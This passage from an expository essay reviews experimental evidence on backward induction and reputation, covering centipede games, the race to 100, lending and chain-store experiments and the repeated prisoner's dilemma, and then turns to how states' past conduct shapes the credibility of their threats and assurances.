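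In the game that Levitt and colleagues used, the first player could stop with $4 and leave $1 for the second player. If he passed and she stopped, he got $2 and she got $8. The total doubled with each pass, and after six passes he got $256 and she got $64. If he passes and plans to stop at his next turn, he gets $16 if she passes too and $2 if she stops, so passing is worthwhile if he thinks she is at least one-in-seven likely to pass. About nine in ten second players passed, and first players who passed earned $44.85 on average.

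Levitt and colleagues also tested whether the same people could reason backwards. In a race to 100, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 is sure to win, because the other player must then leave a total between 91 and 99. The same is true of 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so the second player can always win. Kindness hardly matters here, since only one player can win anything, and the winning moves work against any opponent. In 57% of pairs, someone reached 10 and made no mistakes afterwards. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and only 13% of pairs solved the game at the first move.

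Of the fifteen players who made no mistakes in either race, ten moved first in the centipede game, and none of them stopped at once. They could clearly reason backwards, so they must have had some other reason to pass. One Grandmaster said that he would have stopped against an enemy, but that his opponent was a friend he could trust. He knew only that his opponent was probably another chess player at the tournament, so his trust came from what he thought of chess players, not from anything his opponent had done. Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players often cooperate, for instance by agreeing in advance to a draw or to split the prize money.

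Palacios-Huerta and Volij think the players in their experiment stopped because they expected one another to reason backwards. They also varied the opponent in laboratory games. Students came closer to the backward-induction outcome when they played against chess players, and chess players stopped at the first move less often when they played against students. This is good evidence that people's choices depend on whom they think they are facing. It doesn't explain why chess players stopped in one experiment and passed in the other, and nobody has convincingly reconciled the two results.

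Martin Dufwenberg and Matt Van Essen's *King of the Hill* (2018) presents a test of backward induction in which each player moves only once, so no one's earlier choice can be evidence about their own later choice. If people still depart from backward induction in such a game, the cause must be something else, such as kindness, a mistake, or doubt about players who have yet to move. Results from the race to 100 suggest that mistakes could explain much of the departure, since even strong chess players usually missed the solution when the winning totals were less obvious.

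### Asking players what they expect

Choices alone don't show what players believe, so Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, asked players about their beliefs. 120 students played a three-move centipede game for 15 rounds, with a new random opponent each time. The total payoff grew as play continued for half of them and was always 50 for the rest. The payoffs were set so that, in both versions, player 1 should continue if he saw at least a one-in-three chance that player 2 would, and player 2 should continue if she saw at least a two-in-three chance that he would be generous at the end.

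Player 2 stated her expectations before she knew what player 1 had done, and again if he had continued. Forward induction implies that she should then be certain that he hopes she will continue and that he means to take at the end. Wang found that few players had this belief. Even fewer had it when the total was fixed, although this difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.09).

This counts against forward induction as a description of how people interpret surprises, but it is less informative about how far they revise their forecasts. Player 2 fails Wang's test if 95% sure that player 1 will take, and also if 95% sure that player 1 will be generous, but has a reason to continue only in the second case.

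Some of Wang's other results point towards kindness. More first players planned to continue and then take, and more expected player 2 to continue, when continuing increased the total than when the total was fixed. Wang suggests that some people care about the total as well as their own share, and that others expect to meet such people. With experience, second players in the fixed-total version gradually became more confident that their opponents were rational and that their opponents expected them to be rational too. Second players showed no such trend when the total grew.

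All the players had to choose a complete plan in advance, so the second forecast was about a choice that player 1 had already made but not yet revealed. People sometimes play centipede games differently when they have to plan in advance.

### The same game after a different start

The most direct way to test whether expectations are independent of past conduct is to compare how people play after a surprising move with how they play when the same game starts at that point. In *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016) made almost exactly this comparison. Fifty students in Groningen played against a computer that often began with a move that backward induction rules out. The students knew that in each game the computer chose its best reply to some plan it attributed to them, and that it didn't learn from one game to the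 next.

One of the games was Reny's four-move game, in which the student played second, against a computer. Forward induction would lead her to continue if the computer made a surprising first move. In a shortened version, she moved first and faced the same choices, but both forward and backward induction would lead her to stop. Students who used forward induction should therefore have continued more often after the surprising move than in the shortened game. Only six of the fifty did, and 24 did the opposite.

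The students continued more often in Reny's game than in a centipede game with similar payoffs, as forward induction predicts. But the two games also differed in the certain payoff the computer could get by stopping at its next turn instead of gambling on the student's last move. Many students may have considered only how that payoff compared with the gamble.

To rule this out, Ghosh, Heifetz and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?*, varied only how much the computer had turned down by continuing. Sometimes it had turned down more than it could get by stopping at its next turn, so its first move made sense only as an attempt to get the largest prize. At other times it had turned down less. Fifty new students were significantly more likely to continue when the computer had turned down more (p < 0.01).

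This is direct evidence against the view that expectations don't depend on history, but the effect came from a minority of the students. Fourteen responded clearly in the predicted direction and five in the opposite direction, while the other 31 behaved much the same in both cases. When the students explained their choices, most talked about risk. They also had little reason to look for a lasting trait such as generosity, because they knew how the computer chose its moves and knew to treat each game as if it were against a new opponent.

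### Loans and price wars

In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (1988), Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt tested the 1982 theory of reputation with a lending game. A borrower met eight lenders in turn, each of whom knew what he had done before. A lender got 10 if she refused the loan, got 40 if the borrower repaid it, and lost 100 if he kept the money. She should therefore lend only if she thought the chance of repayment was at least 11/14 (about 79%). An ordinary borrower got 60 by repaying and 150 by keeping the money. One borrower in three had different payoffs, which made repaying the better choice.

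Once the players had some practice, lenders usually lent in the early rounds and became more cautious later. Most ordinary borrowers repaid at first and defaulted towards the end, and a borrower who had defaulted found it much harder to get another loan. This is broadly what the theory predicts, but ordinary borrowers repaid more often than it predicts from the odds that Camerer and Weigelt had announced. The theory fitted the results better if the players were assumed to have come to the experiment already believing that about 17% of ordinary borrowers would repay even when it cost them money.

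In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (1994), Yun Joo Jung, John Kagel and Dan Levin ran a similar experiment with the chain-store game. Some stores had payoffs that made fighting worthwhile in itself, and entrants didn't know which kind they faced. Inexperienced players made little use of this uncertainty. With experience, ordinary stores learned to fight early entrants and share the market with late ones.

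Price wars declined as the last town approached, which suggests that stores were fighting to influence later entrants. Kindness can't explain a price war, and although spite or error could, neither would normally disappear towards the end. Players also needed practice, whereas the theory assumes that they understand from the start what a reputation will be worth. They seem to have learned about the game itself as well as about their opponents.

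### Cooperation with a known last round

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), James Andreoni and John Miller designed an experiment to separate the effects of kindness and reputation. Some people played ten rounds with the same partner before moving on to another, while others had a new partner every round. Kindness and confusion should be equally common in both groups, but only people who kept the same partner could gain from a reputation. Those people cooperated considerably more, especially in the early rounds.

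Andreoni and Miller also varied what people believed about their partners. They told one group it had an even chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, and another that the chance was one in a thousand. The first group kept cooperating for longer. So uncertainty about a partner's type can sustain cooperation, as Kreps and colleagues had argued. But even people who changed partners every round, and so had no reputation to protect, cooperated some of the time. Some of them were probably altruists, in which case other players were right to suspect that altruists existed.

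The largest body of evidence on these games comes from *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), for which Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel reanalysed earlier experiments and ran new ones with four or eight rounds and two sets of payoffs. As people gained experience, many settled on a plan to cooperate until the other player defected or until a certain round, and then defect to the end.

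People who follow such a plan respond to conduct, because they stop cooperating after a single defection. Their choices look the same whether they have concluded that the other player is selfish or are following a shared rule of answering defection with defection. They also learned from their opponents collectively what no single opponent could have taught them, and began to defect a little earlier after partners had defected near the end of several games. This is backward induction by trial and error, and it is slow. In the longer games, early cooperation survived even after people had played many of them, particularly when the payoffs made cooperation attractive.

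### Does backing down damage a state's credibility?

Governments can't rerun a crisis with a different opponent, so the evidence about states is much harder to interpret. Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a country's reputation for action is one of the few things worth fighting over. He thought this was a good reason for the United States to have fought in Korea. If he was right, a government may have to defend something of little value to it so that others will believe it would defend something more important.

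Jonathan Mercer disputed this in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), using crises among the European powers before the First World War. He argues that people explain conduct they dislike by character and conduct they like by circumstances. When an adversary backs down, its rivals are pleased and attribute the retreat to the situation, so they don't expect it to back down next time. When it stands firm, they decide that it is stubborn. On this account, expectations respond to only some conduct. Kreps and Wilson's model has the opposite asymmetry, since early on the store reveals its type by giving way, not by fighting.

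Daryl Press rejected the influence of past conduct more broadly in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He compared two explanations of how leaders judge a threat, one based on whether the other side has kept its word before and the other on whether it now has the power to carry out the threat and enough at stake to want to. He studied what leaders said to one another during the crises of the 1930s and the later crises over Berlin and Cuba, and found that they mostly discussed power and interests. From 1958, for example, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over West Berlin and let them pass, yet American and British leaders took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

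Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that interests and reputation are not really rival explanations. Nobody can directly observe how much a government cares about an island or an ally. Its past actions are part of the evidence, so a leader who talks only about an opponent's interests may have inferred them from its record.

They also argued that critics had looked for evidence of reputation in the wrong place, because a reputation that works prevents crises. Suppose 100 governments have a quarrel with a country. If it has a record of standing firm, ten of them challenge it, and if it has a record of backing down, forty do. The record of firmness therefore prevents thirty crises. But a historian who studies the ten that happened will read the papers of leaders whom the record failed to deter. Those leaders may say little about the record, because they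 had already decided that the country was too weak or had too little at stake this time.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used statistics on militarised disputes between states to see which states faced new challenges. States that had backed down were more likely to become targets later, even in disputes that didn't closely resemble the earlier one. The finding is evidence against the view that past conduct doesn't matter. It doesn't fully establish that the retreats caused the later challenges, though, because states choose when to back down. A government with a divided army or an empty treasury may retreat today and attract another challenge next year for the same reason. Researchers can adjust for differences in military strength, but rivals may know about weaknesses that are missing from the data.

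### States and their leaders

An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning a country's record at random. Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth did this in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018) to test whether a reputation belongs to a country or to its leader. They ran two surveys, one about an abstract conflict and the other about a detailed crisis between the United States and Iran. They found that the country's record had large effects and the leader's own record had more moderate ones. The leader's record mattered more when the leader had more influence over the decision.

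A new leader is in much the same position as Asheim and Brunnschweiler's player 3, who takes over player 1's last move. If observers treated different people's choices as independent, a change of leader would erase the country's reputation. Respondents in these surveys evidently didn't treat them as independent, and they may well have been right, since a new leader usually inherits the same army, advisers and national interests.

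Words can sometimes change expectations without a track record to support them. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, describes how Russia asked Germany in 1876 what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately and very cautiously that it could not guarantee its neutrality. It had made no public promise that would be embarrassing to break, and its wording was too vague for anyone to catch it in a lie. Russia still expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary from then on.

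Trager explains this by the risk that the reply created for Germany. A government that believes another is hostile may look for new allies or build up its army. Germany would have had little reason to run that risk if it had not cared about Austria's survival, so the Russians could take the reply seriously. Trager does think that states have valued a reputation for keeping their commitments. But in a case like this, a historian who saw only that Russian expectations had changed might wrongly attribute the change to Germany's past conduct.

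### When a record of punishment weakens a threat

Studies of reputation between states have concentrated on whether a country will carry out its threats. A threat also requires the other side to believe that it will be left alone if it complies. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, makes the deterrent value of a threat proportional to

$$P(\text{punishment} \mid \text{defiance}) - P(\text{punishment} \mid \text{compliance}).$$

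Suppose that after a state carries out a series of harsh reprisals, others put the chance of punishment after defiance at 0.9 instead of 0.7, and the chance of punishment after compliance at 0.4 instead of 0.1. The state is now more frightening but deters less, because defiance adds only 0.5 to the chance of punishment, down from 0.6.

Max Abrahms argued in 2013 that extreme violence makes terrorists' threats believable, but often leads governments to infer extreme aims and doubt that concessions would bring peace. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) finds similar difficulties in American foreign policy. When American forces crossed the 38th parallel in Korea in October 1950, Mao Zedong concluded that the United States was bent on aggression and dismissed its later promises of restraint. In 2002 and 2003, Saddam Hussein had little reason to meet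 American demands about weapons if he expected the United States to overthrow him anyway.

Cases like these are suggestive, but governments may have had other reasons to resist. Todd Sechser's 2016 study of threats between states, which Cebul and colleagues build on, provides broader evidence. Targets were more likely to resist a challenger that had acted aggressively towards them before, was close by, or could project its power over long distances. All three make further demands more likely. Sechser acknowledged that his data couldn't prove that fear of those demands was why targets resisted.

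Cebul and colleagues tested this explanation by surveying 1,028 Americans in March 2018. The survey described an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatened to put pressure on American forces in the region if the United States refused. Some respondents read that China had military superiority there, and others that the United States did. All of them read that China had earlier agreed to divide another group of islands with Vietnam, but some read that it had kept to the agreement and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more. The table gives the average effect of each change on respondents' answers.

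| | China is militarily superior | China kept its agreement with Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that China would carry out its threat (5-point scale) | +0.40 | No clear effect |
| Belief that China would leave US forces alone if the US gave way (5-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist the demand (4-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

China's conduct towards Vietnam therefore changed what people expected it to do to the United States. The effect on their trust in China's assurances was modest, a little over a quarter of the usual spread in the answers. Cebul and colleagues estimate that a record of restraint made people about 13% less willing to resist. Restraint did not make China's threat less credible, so a state may be able to look both firm and restrained. Military superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance less believable, and in this scenario the threat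 had the larger effect.

The respondents were members of the public who knew little about this imaginary China beyond the survey's description. Real leaders have much more information about power and interests, so a single past agreement might influence them less. The survey also varied whether China had kept a bargain, not whether it had carried out earlier threats, so it supports the claim that restraint builds trust but doesn't test Abrahms's claim that violence destroys it.

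Myerson expects this problem to be worst for the strongest countries. A weak state may have trouble convincing others that it will fight, but few of them will worry that it will keep making new demands. A powerful state has trouble convincing others that its demands will stop. Its voters can make this harder, because they tend to admire leaders who punish provocations and to see those who reassure an adversary as weak.

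A record of restraint can be valuable even to a country that has just won its wars. After Prussia defeated Austria, Otto von Bismarck avoided taking Austrian land, and he later used treaties to persuade other powers that Germany wanted no more territory. Cebul and colleagues credit this policy with delaying an alliance between France and Russia. The United States set a less reassuring record in Libya. Muammar al-Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme after 2003, having repeatedly sought assurances that the Americans would not try to remove him. They intervened against his government in 2011, and other leaders offered a similar deal know that they did.
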